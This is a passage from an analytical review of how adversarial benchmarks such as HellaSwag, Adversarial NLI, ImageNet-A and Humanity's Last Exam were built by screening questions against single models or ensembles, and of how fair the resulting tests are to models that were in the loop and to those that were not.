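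Kiela and colleagues hoped that an ensemble could stand in for future models. Two older datasets allow a test of this idea, because stronger models appeared after the filtering was done. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. A language model wrote 1,023 possible wrong endings for each caption. In each round of filtering, the researchers trained a classifier on part of the data, then went through the rest and replaced wrong endings that it easily recognised with others that fooled it.

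The classifier was an ensemble of four small models with different designs, trained together. The first used the length of the text and how predictable it was to a language model, and the second averaged the words' embeddings. The third was a convolutional network that detected short phrases, and the fourth was a recurrent network that used the 100 most common words and the parts of speech of the others. Fooling only the first model left the ensemble's accuracy at about 60 percent, and fooling the others as well brought it close to chance, so the four designs together evidently caught more than one did alone.

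The best model Zellers and colleagues tested on the finished dataset scored 59.2 percent, and people scored 88. The researchers warned that the filters targeted only style and that subtler clues probably remained. BERT came out later the same year and soon scored over 86 percent.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated why BERT did so well on SWAG. It scored 86.7 percent normally and 74.8 percent when given only the endings, without the caption. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. BERT had apparently learned to tell human writing from the older language model's writing, a difference that four different filters had not removed from the dataset.

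This shows that a variety of designs can't make up for a lack of ability, but not that ensembles fail in general. All four members were deliberately shallow, so SWAG did not meet Kiela and colleagues' condition that the models should not be too bad at their task. The pool also limited the results, because a filter can only choose from the examples in it. When the researchers filtered the old endings with BERT-Large itself, its accuracy never dropped below about 75 percent, because too few of those endings could pass for human writing. With endings from GPT, a better language model, it dropped below 30 percent.

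HellaSwag therefore changed both the generator and the filter, using GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large alone to filter them. The resulting 70,000 questions were hard for every available model, and the one strong filter made the test harder for other models than SWAG's four weak filters had. BERT-Large scored 47.3 percent and GPT scored 41.7 percent. An older model that had reached 59 percent on SWAG scored only 33.3 percent, while people scored 95.6 percent.

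BERT-Large came first even though it had been the filter, which seems to contradict the disadvantage that Phang and colleagues found. A later quality check explains much of this, because it removed many of the endings that had fooled BERT-Large. Straight after filtering, BERT-Large scored 25.5 percent on the questions based on videos, where guessing gives 25 percent. People scored only 60 percent, because the filter had chosen many wrong endings that sounded reasonable. The researchers had people replace these endings over several rounds. On the finished video questions, people scored 94 percent and BERT-Large scored 51.7 percent.

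To estimate how hard the dataset would be for future models, Zellers and colleagues filtered the how-to questions with weaker models and tested BERT-Large on the results. Filtering with the SWAG ensemble barely lowered BERT-Large's score. BERT-Large scored 63 percent after filtering with BERT-Base, which has the same design and a third as many parameters, compared with about 41 percent when BERT-Large was itself the filter. Filtering with even a good model therefore gave only a limited indication of how hard the questions would be for the next one.

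They also extrapolated that reaching human level by pretraining alone would take a billion GPU-hours without better algorithms or hardware. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, about the human score. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that reports on new models still include HellaSwag. It criticises the dataset for nonsensical text, questions with more than one acceptable answer, and answers that a model can guess without the context, the same fault that had made SWAG a poor test.

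### ImageNet-A and classifiers of other designs

Work on image classification has used a stricter filter and a wider range of architectures. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of object and filtered them with two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, that had been adapted to the 200 classes in different ways. They kept an image only if both versions misclassified all ten crops of it and gave the right class no more than 15 percent confidence. This is a demanding form of the all-members rule, with two members of the same architecture. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed. The researchers then limited how often each kind of confusion could appear and picked clear images by hand, which left 7,500 images, 80 of them dragonflies. They estimate that people recognise about 90 percent of the final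 images.

A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2 percent on this set, called ImageNet-A, and DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, scored about 2 percent. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90 percent on standard images of the same objects. The images were also hard for vision Transformers, which do not use convolution. A small one scored 19.0 percent and a larger one 28.2 percent. So filtering with a single architecture found many images that were also hard for quite different architectures.

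Pretraining on about ten times as many images also helped, raising ResNet-50 to 11.4 percent. A ResNet-50 with redesigned internal blocks reached 14.6 percent, not far below the small Transformer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the Transformer's training method may explain the remaining gap.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) included ImageNet-A in a study of 204 classifiers. On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected without adversarial filtering, a model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet predicted its score almost exactly. On ImageNet-A, the relationship bent sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used as the filter. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance, and above that level scores rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy. The filter's accuracy thus affected the scores of all the other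 models, including those with different architectures. Adding a second architecture of the same accuracy to the filter might have spread the disadvantage more fairly, but this evidence suggests that the bend would probably have stayed in the same place, with scores still rising steeply above it.

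## Annotation rounds run against several models at once

Having annotators write against several models at once can change what they write, which filtering cannot do. This is much of the appeal of the Dynabench proposal. A few projects have tried versions of this approach for natural language inference, quiz questions and questions about images.

### Copies of RoBERTa in Adversarial NLI

The largest of these projects is Adversarial NLI. Its first round put a single BERT-Large model in the loop. For the second round, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa-Large models with the best settings they had found, varying only the seed. These models classified the annotators' sentences under the random-draw rule. The third round worked the same way, with new RoBERTa models also trained on the second round's data.

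| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | One BERT | Several RoBERTas | Several RoBERTas |
| Passages | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
| Training sentences | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test sentences | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Model disagreed with the annotator | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Other people confirmed the error | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Average number of attempts | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

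The confirmed error rate fell by more than half after the first round, but the random draw was only one of several changes. RoBERTa was a stronger model than BERT, and it had also trained on the first round's sentences and on FEVER, a collection of factual claims paired with evidence. The third round added news, fiction, transcripts and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages. The confirmed error rate on that round's Wikipedia passages alone was 6.92 percent, so the small overall rise came from the new kinds of text.

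More of the apparent successes also failed the label check in the later rounds. Other people rejected about 38 percent of the sentences on which the model and the annotator disagreed in the first round, and about half in the later rounds. When a model is hard to fool, a larger share of the disagreements will be the annotator's mistake.

RoBERTa scored well below the roughly 33 percent expected from guessing on the sentences written against it. With the second round's training data it scored 19.3 percent on that round's test, and with the third round's it scored 20.4 percent on the third test. Nie and colleagues conclude that annotators had found weaknesses of this class of model, not of one particular copy. If each sentence had exploited a quirk of the copy it was tested on, the other copies would have answered most of the sentences correctly.

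Some of this low score may be automatic, because the scored models may have been in the loop, and a model in the loop gets zero on the sentences that fooled it. Nie and colleagues do not give the number of copies. With three, an overall score of 19.3 percent would mean 29 percent on the sentences that fooled the other two, which is not far from guessing. With ten, it would mean 21 percent on the sentences that fooled the other nine.

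RoBERTa models trained on other data are a better test because they were not in the loop. The table gives accuracy in percent for several training sets. "Earlier rounds" means the adversarial rounds before the one used as the test.

| Training data | Model | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | BERT | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| SNLI and MNLI | RoBERTa | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| SNLI, MNLI and earlier rounds | BERT | 32.6 | 33.4 |
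| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and earlier rounds | RoBERTa | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds | BERT | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds | XLNet | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds | RoBERTa | 48.9 | 44.4 |

A RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI still scored below chance on both rounds. It scored 3.5 and 6.7 points lower than a BERT with the same training, although it was about 4 points better on MNLI. These results support the conclusion about the class of model, and the below-chance scores agree with the one Phang and colleagues found for their own RoBERTa.

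The result gives moderate support to seed ensembles. With copies drawn at random, annotators wrote sentences that also fooled RoBERTa models they had never faced. But Nie and colleagues ran no round against a single RoBERTa, so the random draw may not have been the cause. In *Beat the AI*, questions written against one RoBERTa also fooled most retrained copies. Nie and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about mixing architectures, because all the copies were RoBERTa. Extra seeds do not remove the kind of model dependence seen in RoBERTa's deficit relative to BERT.

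### BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa after retraining

Nie and colleagues also report that BERT and XLNet, another pretrained model, outperform RoBERTa on the two rounds written against RoBERTa. They infer that the three models have different weaknesses and that more examples alone will not fix RoBERTa's.

The comparison is uneven because the BERT and XLNet models had trained on all three rounds, while the RoBERTa model had trained only on the first two. When all three have the same training data, BERT trails RoBERTa by 0.6 points in the second round and 0.9 in the third, and XLNet leads RoBERTa by 1.8 and 3.9 points. A score near 50 percent on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so only XLNet's lead in the third round is large enough to suggest a real difference. Small changes in training affect scores about as much as the choice of model does. BERT scored 46.1 percent on the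 third round when trained without FEVER and 43.5 percent with it.

RoBERTa still did worse on the rounds written against it than its results elsewhere would suggest. It led BERT by 5 points on MNLI, and it led XLNet by 6.2 points on the first round's test, which was written against neither RoBERTa nor XLNet. Those leads shrank or reversed on RoBERTa's own rounds, as they would if it had a lasting handicap there.

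However, all three models may have scored too close to a floor for their ranking to mean much. Nie and colleagues trained another RoBERTa on the annotators' sentences without the passages. It scored 46.3 percent on the second round and 42.8 percent on the third, within 3 points of the RoBERTa that was given the passages too. That RoBERTa gained so little from the passages that it must have relied mostly on how the sentences were worded.

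The second round's training data, written against RoBERTa, was also useful for training BERT, which was not in the loop for that round. Adding it raised BERT's score on the first round's test, which consists entirely of sentences that had fooled BERT, from 44.2 to 57.3 percent. RoBERTa's score on the same test rose only from 68.7 to 71.2 percent. The second round supplied almost three times as much training data as the first, so quantity probably explains part of BERT's improvement.

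Only about 4 percent of these training sentences in the second round and 6 percent in the third had fooled a model, as estimated from each round's confirmed error rate after setting aside the development and test sentences. The benefit to BERT may therefore come more from steering than from selection.

Another experiment in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Nie and colleagues compared training sets of equal size and found that confirmed fooling examples were much more useful to RoBERTa than unconfirmed examples, which left its accuracy at chance by the later rounds. Kaushik and colleagues had found little difference between selected and unselected questions, but their unselected set included some fooling questions, while the unconfirmed set here included none. This experiment's tests also contained only fooling examples, which favours training data of the same kind.

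### The kinds of inference in each round

Different models in the loop could lead annotators to write different kinds of sentence. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) examined this in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*. A linguist spent several hundred hours labelling the reasoning needed for all 3,200 development sentences. A second expert labelled 200 of them and agreed with 92 percent of the linguist's decisions about broad categories.

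Reasoning about numbers, such as ages and dates, appeared in 40.8 percent of the first round's sentences, 38.5 percent of the second's and 20.3 percent of the third's. Williams and colleagues suggest that the share may have fallen in the second round because the models had learned to handle numbers and annotators had switched to other kinds of reasoning, but a drop of 2.3 points could easily be chance.

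The drop was larger in the third round because the new sources offered fewer numbers to write about than Wikipedia, whose articles often begin with dates. Numerical reasoning appeared in 3.5 percent of the sentences about fiction and 17.2 percent of those about news, compared with 39.7 percent of the Wikipedia sentences from all three rounds. The shares in the first two rounds imply that about 40 percent of the third round's 200 Wikipedia sentences involved numbers, so annotators relied on numbers as much as before when they wrote about the same kind of passage.

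Another category, which covers comparisons, negation, idioms and simple implications, is more likely to show an effect of the model. Its share grew from 31.4 to 41.2 percent when RoBERTa replaced BERT between the first two rounds, which used the same source of passages. By the same calculation, it stayed at about 42 percent on the third round's Wikipedia passages, as RoBERTa received more training. The higher limit on attempts may also have encouraged annotators to try other ideas.

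RoBERTa had difficulty with all five main categories of inference. On the second round's sentences, a RoBERTa from that round's loop gave the correct label an average probability of between 0.16 and 0.21 in each category, compared with between 0.25 and 0.31 for the BERT from the first round. BERT was also less certain of its answers, which moves its average closer to one third. Even so, nothing suggests that rebalancing the categories would make the test fair to RoBERTa.

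Williams and colleagues also measured how closely the models' predictions agreed. The RoBERTa models from the second and third rounds had a correlation of 0.70, even though the later one had trained on an additional round. XLNet and several other models had correlations above 0.50 with one another and slightly negative correlations with the RoBERTa models. The negative correlations would make these models useful in an ensemble with RoBERTa, but they were also the least accurate models in the study. XLNet had scored highest on both later rounds in the original paper, so its training probably differed here, and the negative correlations may not be typical. Williams and colleagues suggest only that more diverse ensembles might make sense.

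### Dynabench's fourth round

Dynabench's fourth NLI round was meant to use an ensemble of two models, but Kiela and colleagues do not name the models or explain how they were used to judge a sentence.

Their early total of 170,294 NLI examples is 1,029 more than the first three rounds contain, although they do not explain what they counted. They report no model scores from the fourth round. Phang and colleagues, writing later in 2021, used only the first three rounds.

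Scores from this round would not have isolated the effect of the second architecture, because the passages also came from a wider range of Wikipedia articles and annotators were asked to explain both why a label was correct and why a model might get it wrong. A fair comparison would have needed another group of annotators working on the same passages against only one of the two models.

### Quiz questions against two very different systems

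The text-search system and the neural network in *Trick Me If You Can* differed from each other far more than BERT and RoBERTa do. In the first round, everyone wrote questions against the search system. In the second, people wrote against one system or the other, so no question had to fool both.

The writing interface made steering easy by showing the system's five best guesses and highlighting the words that had influenced them most. In one example, a writer saw that an archivist's name gave away the answer to a question about Johannes Brahms. The writer described the archivist's job instead, and the system guessed Chopin.

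The study also tested the questions on a third system, a simpler neural network that no questions had been written against. Its accuracy was 54.1 percent on ordinary questions and 32.4 percent on those from the first round. In the second round, questions written against the search system were again hard for all three systems. Questions written against the other neural network were hard for both neural systems but had little effect on the search system.

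Because transfer was lopsided, an ensemble of these two systems using the random-draw rule would probably have collected many questions that were hard only for neural networks. The all-members rule would have removed most of these and might have left a set much like the one written against the search system alone, since those questions usually fooled the neural network anyway. If so, adding a second architecture would have reduced the number of questions without making them much more general. Annotators who had to fool both systems might have found new tactics, but nobody in the study was asked to do this.

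The questions written to fool the simple search system were also hard for a much stronger system, which combined neural networks, text search and a database of facts. The stronger system had beaten a team of experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300 to 30 to a comparable team on these. The second match had only forty questions, but the reversal is very large. Questions written against one model can therefore expose weaknesses in later systems that do not resemble it.

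### Questions about pictures, with one model or three

Two projects in 2021 collected adversarial questions about pictures, one with a single model in the loop and the other with three. In both, ten people answered each question, and a model's score depended on how many of them had given the same answer as the model.

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) had annotators try to fool a single model, the winner of a 2020 competition. Annotators submitted 75,669 questions, and other people confirmed that 28,522 of them had fooled the model. The model still scored 10.3 percent on the resulting test because people's answers varied and some matched its own. On a sample of questions where all ten people agreed, it scored about 0.1 percent.

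Retrained copies of the same model averaged 26.6 percent. Nine other models that used both the picture and the question scored between 25.1 and 28.7 percent. Sheng and colleagues suggest that annotators had partly overfitted to one copy of the model, unlike in Adversarial NLI, where the whole class of models did poorly. They also suggest that the other models may have scored higher because they chose the best version of each using this dataset's validation questions, which they could not do for the model in the loop.

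Selection alone could produce the same gap, as in the earlier arithmetic for retrained copies. A score of 26.6 percent was also no better than guessing. BERT, which could not see the pictures, scored 26.9 percent, and giving the most common answer for each type of question scored 27.4 percent. Because nearly every model scored at this level, it is impossible to tell from this test whether models of the same design had a disadvantage.

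The clearest exception was M4C, which can read text in pictures. It scored 33.5 percent, although it was less accurate than many of the others on standard questions. Text in the picture supplied the answer to about 15 percent of the validation questions, and annotators also asked many questions that required counting. A test built this way favours models with a skill that the model in the loop lacked, even if they are weaker in other respects.

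In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) used a mixed ensemble for the same reason as Dynabench, to avoid questions that exploited only one model or architecture. For each question, they picked the target model at random from LXMERT and two sizes of UNITER. Both are Transformers, but LXMERT processes pictures and text in separate streams before combining them, while UNITER processes them together. The project collected 243,000 questions about 37,900 pictures over three rounds, retraining the models between rounds.

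Of these projects, this one comes closest to testing the Dynabench proposal, although its ensemble was not very varied. Two of the three models had the same basic design, and all three used the same kind of object detector to process pictures. In the paper's supplement, Li and colleagues acknowledge a bias in their choice of models and plan to include a broader range.

They conclude that annotators found weaknesses that different architectures share. Their main evidence is the score of BUTD, an older non-Transformer model. Trained only on existing data, BUTD scored 19.7 percent on the full test, compared with 18.8 to 20.6 percent for the three models in the loop.

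The detailed results show a small difference that is not visible in this comparison. The next table gives each model's score after training on the same data as the ensemble in that round. The standard questions are from VQA v2, the usual test for this task, and the models were scored on them before any adversarial training.

| Model | In the loop | Standard questions | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
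| UNITER-Base | Yes | 72.7 | 17.4 | 18.7 |
| UNITER-Large | Yes | 73.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| LXMERT | Yes | 72.3 | 17.9 | 19.6 |
| BUTD | No | 67.6 | 20.1 | 21.6 |
| ClipBERT | No | 69.1 | 20.1 | 23.4 |
| VILLA-Base | No | 73.4 | 20.1 | 21.9 |
| VILLA-Large | No | 74.6 | 19.0 | 20.5 |

In the second and third rounds, every model that was not in the loop outscored every model that was, by an average of about 2 points in the second round and more than 3 in the third. Each test had over 8,000 questions, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The first round did not show this pattern, because UNITER-Large, which was in the loop, had the highest score.

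Choosing among three models at random could produce a gap of this size without any deeper difference between architectures. If the tested models are the ones that annotators faced, each should score close to zero on roughly a third of the questions. VILLA, an adversarially trained relative of UNITER, did better than UNITER even though their designs are not very different. But ClipBERT, which processes images differently from the ensemble, had the best score in the third round despite being one of the weaker models on standard questions. The three models in the ensemble shared an object detector, which may have given them a common weakness.

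These scores are also close to what a model gets without the images. UNITER-Base scored 17.8, 17.0 and 21.3 percent on the three rounds without them, and 17.9, 18.6 and 20.2 percent with them. The test was therefore hard for all the architectures, but it could not measure precisely how much the ensemble had reduced its members' disadvantage.

Training on the questions helped every model a little. With data from all three rounds, the models in the loop gained between 4.2 and 5.3 points on the full test, and the two VILLA models gained 4.9 and 6.4. BUTD and ClipBERT, which are unlike the models in the ensemble, gained less, about 3 points each, perhaps because they also had less capacity to learn from the new questions.

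Annotators needed fewer than two attempts per picture on average in every round, even after the models were retrained, so the mixture did not make their task difficult. In samples of 300 questions per round, the share that involved counting rose from 23.3 to 30.0 and then 35.3 percent. Counting was apparently hard for all three models, so annotators could keep using it whichever model they were assigned.

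Comparing the two projects does not show what the ensemble contributed. UNITER-Large scored 26.9 percent on the questions collected against one model and 20.6 percent on those collected against three, but it was in the loop only for the second set. The projects also used different pictures, checking procedures and limits on attempts. Sheng and colleagues took their pictures from the collection behind the standard questions, which the tested models had trained on, while Li and colleagues deliberately chose pictures from other sources.

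### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have randomly assigned some annotators to a single model and others to a mixed ensemble while keeping everything else the same. *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022) lists three neglected themes for the field (how to motivate annotators, how people and models can cooperate, and how their interaction can improve performance) but does not include the composition of the ensemble.

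In a keynote at that workshop, Bowman argued that adversarial collection cannot produce a usable fixed test for comparing future models, partly because it disadvantages systems similar to the current best ones. A mixed ensemble would spread that disadvantage across the leading designs, but a new kind of model could still gain an advantage over all of them. A trial of ensembles would need to measure the fairness of the test separately from the value of the data for training.

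The three parallel groups used by Wallace and colleagues show that such a trial is feasible. Each had 104 to 121 annotators and could finish a round in about a day. One group could face RoBERTa, another an equally accurate model with a different architecture, and a third a random draw between the two. A fourth group facing several RoBERTa models trained with different seeds would separate the effect of architecture from the effect of having more than one model. At least one of these collections would need to be repeated to measure how much two collections with the same setup differ.

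People would have to write the final test set without a model in the loop, and the researchers would need to train, on each dataset, several models that were not used to collect it. The test set would also have to be large. ALBERT scored only 1.2 points higher when Wallace and colleagues trained it on data collected against an updated model instead of a fixed one. If a mixed ensemble has an effect of similar size, detecting it reliably could take several thousand test sentences, far more than the 979 in their study.

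## Questions screened against panels of large language models

Test builders now often check questions against several large language models before accepting them. The projects below do this on a large scale, with models far more capable than BERT or RoBERTa, but none of them provides the missing randomised comparison.

The best known of these tests is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 mostly graduate-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, attracted by $500,000 in prizes and the offer of co-authorship. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) contains harder versions of 23 reasoning tasks from an older test. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with short answers, such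 as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming.

| Test set | Models in the loop | What had to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI), Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic); also OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images | Every model on exact-answer questions, all but one on multiple-choice questions |
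| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini "Thinking" model (Google) | Both models had to score below 70 percent on each task |
| SimpleQA | Four OpenAI models, usually versions of GPT-4 | At least one of the four answers |
| Humanity's First Exam | Two Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5 | At least one of 20 answers, four from each model |

Humanity's Last Exam accepts a question only if every model on its panel gets it wrong, but allows one model to answer a multiple-choice question correctly because a model can guess. SimpleQA and Humanity's First Exam accept a question if at least one model gets it wrong. BIG-Bench Extra Hard applies its threshold to whole tasks, so a question can stay in the test even if both models answer it correctly.

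Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed the screen and went to human reviewers. The screen rejected the other 57,000 or so, or 81 percent. The share of distinct questions that failed is unknown, because contributors could change a question and try again. When a model gave the right answer for bad reasons, the organisers encouraged contributors to alter the question, for example by adding answer choices. The SimpleQA and BIG-Bench Extra Hard papers give no comparable count.

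SimpleQA shows how the weakest model in the panel can set the difficulty under the any-member rule. Towards the end of the collection, Wei and colleagues replaced one of the four GPT-4 models with the older GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier, so that the test would also distinguish between smaller models.

Kazemi and colleagues revised the tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard themselves, in response to how a Gemini model solved them. One of the old tasks asked for the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". Making the expressions longer did not make the task harder for the model, because it wrote a line of Python code to evaluate them. The researchers then replaced some of the "True"s and "False"s with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which code alone cannot evaluate. They point out that if their model had not used code, they might have stopped at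 the longer expressions, and the task would have been too easy for models that do use code.

They conclude that the choice of model "will unavoidably bias the benchmark towards certain types of failure modes". They also warn that it may not be possible to compare the models in the loop fairly with models that were not in it, though they expect newer versions of their reference models to resolve this. That would remove the penalty on the exact models they used, but the tasks would still reflect those models' weaknesses.

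### Asking the same model again

A model that failed every question during screening can still score above zero on the finished test, because language models usually choose each word partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Wei and colleagues measured this by asking models each question 100 times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy, so an answer it gave in 30 percent of its tries was right about 30 percent of the time.

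A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot answer a question. Suppose that each of six models has a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. The question passes the screen if all six fail, which happens 53 percent of the time. Each model still has a 10 percent chance of answering it correctly on the finished test. This is the same effect as in the formula for retrained copies, except that the same model answers again instead of a new copy.

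Retrying increases the effect. A question that a model answers correctly half the time has a 50 percent chance of fooling it on one try, but an 87.5 percent chance of doing so at least once in three tries. A contributor who resubmits an unchanged question may get it accepted by luck alone.

Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores on Humanity's Last Exam to this kind of noise. They chose to leave such questions in, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress. The rule for multiple-choice questions also contributes, because it allows one of the six models to answer each question correctly. About 24 percent of the questions are multiple-choice, so this rule alone could give the models in the loop an average score of about 4 percent. Reviewers also revised some questions after the screen, and a different model judged the answers in the final evaluation.

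Phan and colleagues describe the low scores at release as "partially by design". OpenAI's o1 scored 8 percent on questions that had passed a screen by a panel of models that included o1. Experts trying to write difficult questions failed this screen on four out of five attempts, so the same models would have scored much higher on everything the experts submitted.

Humanity's First Exam has a much milder screen. If five models each answer a task correctly 95 percent of the time, 20 independent answers will include at least one error 64 percent of the time, so it is unsurprising that the five best models still get 96 to 98 percent of the finished tasks right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues use repeated sampling for a different purpose, to measure how reliable the models are. A model with a 90 percent chance of success on each try will almost certainly succeed at least once in four tries,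 but has only a 66 percent chance of succeeding all four times. When models had to be right across repeated runs and closely related versions of each task, the five best averaged 85.8 percent.

### Scores inside and outside the loop

The next table gives models' accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam at its release. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini cannot process images, so their scores cover only the questions without images.

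| Model | In the loop | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% |

Models that were not used to screen the questions had no consistent advantage over those that were. Grok 2, which was not in the loop, scored within the range of the three comparable models that were. DeepSeek-R1, also not in the loop, is best compared with o1, which was, because both work through a problem at length before answering. On the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5 percent and o1 scored 7.8 percent.

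A few older or smaller models that were not on the screening panel did surprisingly well, but their scores were too close to what guessing could produce for their order to mean much. *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), Scale AI's leaderboard for an earlier version of the test, lists Llama 3.2 90B at 5.5 percent, Qwen2-VL-72B at 4.7 percent, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 4.2 percent each. Claude 3 Opus tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it was the weaker model on SimpleQA. A small penalty on the models in the loop would produce this pattern. However, each score has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, and a model that guessed on every multiple-choice question could score close to 5 percent overall.

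The largest gap is between o1 and o3-mini, both from OpenAI, and it depends heavily on the subject. On questions without images, o3-mini led o1 18.6 percent to 7.4 percent in mathematics and 15.3 percent to 6.9 percent in physics, but trailed 5.2 percent to 8.8 percent in the humanities and 9 percent to 10 percent in chemistry. If o3-mini had gained mainly from being absent from the screening panel, it should have gained in most subjects. Its strength in mathematics and physics better explains the gap.

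On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the Thinking model that was in the loop scored 20.2 percent, between two reasoning models that were not in the loop, DeepSeek-R1 (6.8 percent) and o3-mini (44.8 percent). The main score is a harmonic mean across tasks, which heavily penalises a model that fails even a few tasks completely. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on two tasks, in some cases because its very long answers went off track before reaching a conclusion. On a small sample of the questions, scored by ordinary accuracy, DeepSeek-R1 beat every general-purpose model.

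Some tasks might have exploited a weakness peculiar to Google's models, but one about arranging meetings did not. The Gemini 2.0 models scored 1 percent or less on it and o3-mini scored 68.5 percent, but DeepSeek-R1 scored zero. Being related to the models in the loop also did not seem to lower the scores of Google's other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not in the loop, scored 9.8 percent overall, compared with 6.0 percent for GPT-4o. The tasks were also hard for o3-mini, which scored above 70 percent on only five of the 23 (the paper's text says four).

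SimpleQA's results also favour OpenAI, whose models were in the loop. GPT-4o answered 38.2 percent of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9 percent. Claude declined to answer 35 percent of the questions and GPT-4o 1 percent, but Claude was right more often when it answered. GPT-4o had a smaller lead, 38.4 to 35.0, on an F-score that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

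Wei and colleagues call Claude's low score a "good sanity check" because it suggests that the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's models. That inference is reasonable, but the questions could still be biased against those models. GPT-4o might have led Claude by much more on questions that the same people wrote without seeing any model's answers.

### One company's models or several

The published scores do not show that screening questions with models from several companies makes a test fairer. If it did, models in the loop should be at a smaller disadvantage on Humanity's Last Exam than on SimpleQA and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which were each screened with a single company's models. But on SimpleQA, the company in the loop scored higher than its rivals, and on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the model in the loop beat one rival that was not in the loop and lost to another. The gaps on Humanity's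 Last Exam are mostly small, but the scores are also low, which leaves little room for a large gap.

The tests also differ in too many other ways. Humanity's Last Exam leans towards advanced mathematics, SimpleQA rewards memory for obscure facts, and many BIG-Bench Extra Hard tasks involve long puzzles. A model can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another whether or not it was in the loop. Multiple-choice questions allow guessing, while SimpleQA lets a model decline to answer. The models that were not in the loop were often newer, and it is hard to tell which were as strong as those in the loop.

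SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam also used different selection rules, so a difference between the tests could come from the rules even if the same models had screened both. SimpleQA allowed up to three of the four answers to a question to be right, so the models in the loop could average as much as 75 percent on the answers used for screening. On the exact-answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam, that average had to be zero.

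Humanity's Last Exam screened questions against models from three companies, but OpenAI supplied two of the four models for questions with images and four of the six for the rest. Its models had more chances to eliminate a question, so the remaining questions may be especially hard for similar models.

Researchers could make a much better comparison with the log of 70,000 attempts if it includes each model's answers. They could select one set of questions that fooled all of OpenAI's models and another of the same size that fooled a panel with one model from each company, then score the same models on both sets. Scoring those models on a random sample of all the attempts would show how they compare without selection. This design would hold subject, format and model strength nearly constant. Like any filtering of saved questions, it would leave out steering.

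Later results show how quickly a panel can become outdated. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025. On 1 May 2026, Scale AI's figures, as reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, still put the leader at 46.4 percent. By December 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' current leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 54.8 percent. The fact that every model in the 2024 panel had failed a question was therefore a poor guide to whether models would find it hard two years later.

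The May figures also show no sign of a lasting penalty for the companies that supplied the panel. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46.4 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro 44.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 36.2 percent. Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from a company outside the panel, scored 40.6 percent.

Further progress on the test will be harder to interpret because some of its answers are doubtful. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the published answers, and with about 18 percent in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. A strict screen like this one raises the share of wrong labels, as calculated earlier. Wei and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 3 percent for SimpleQA, which had a looser screen and simpler questions.

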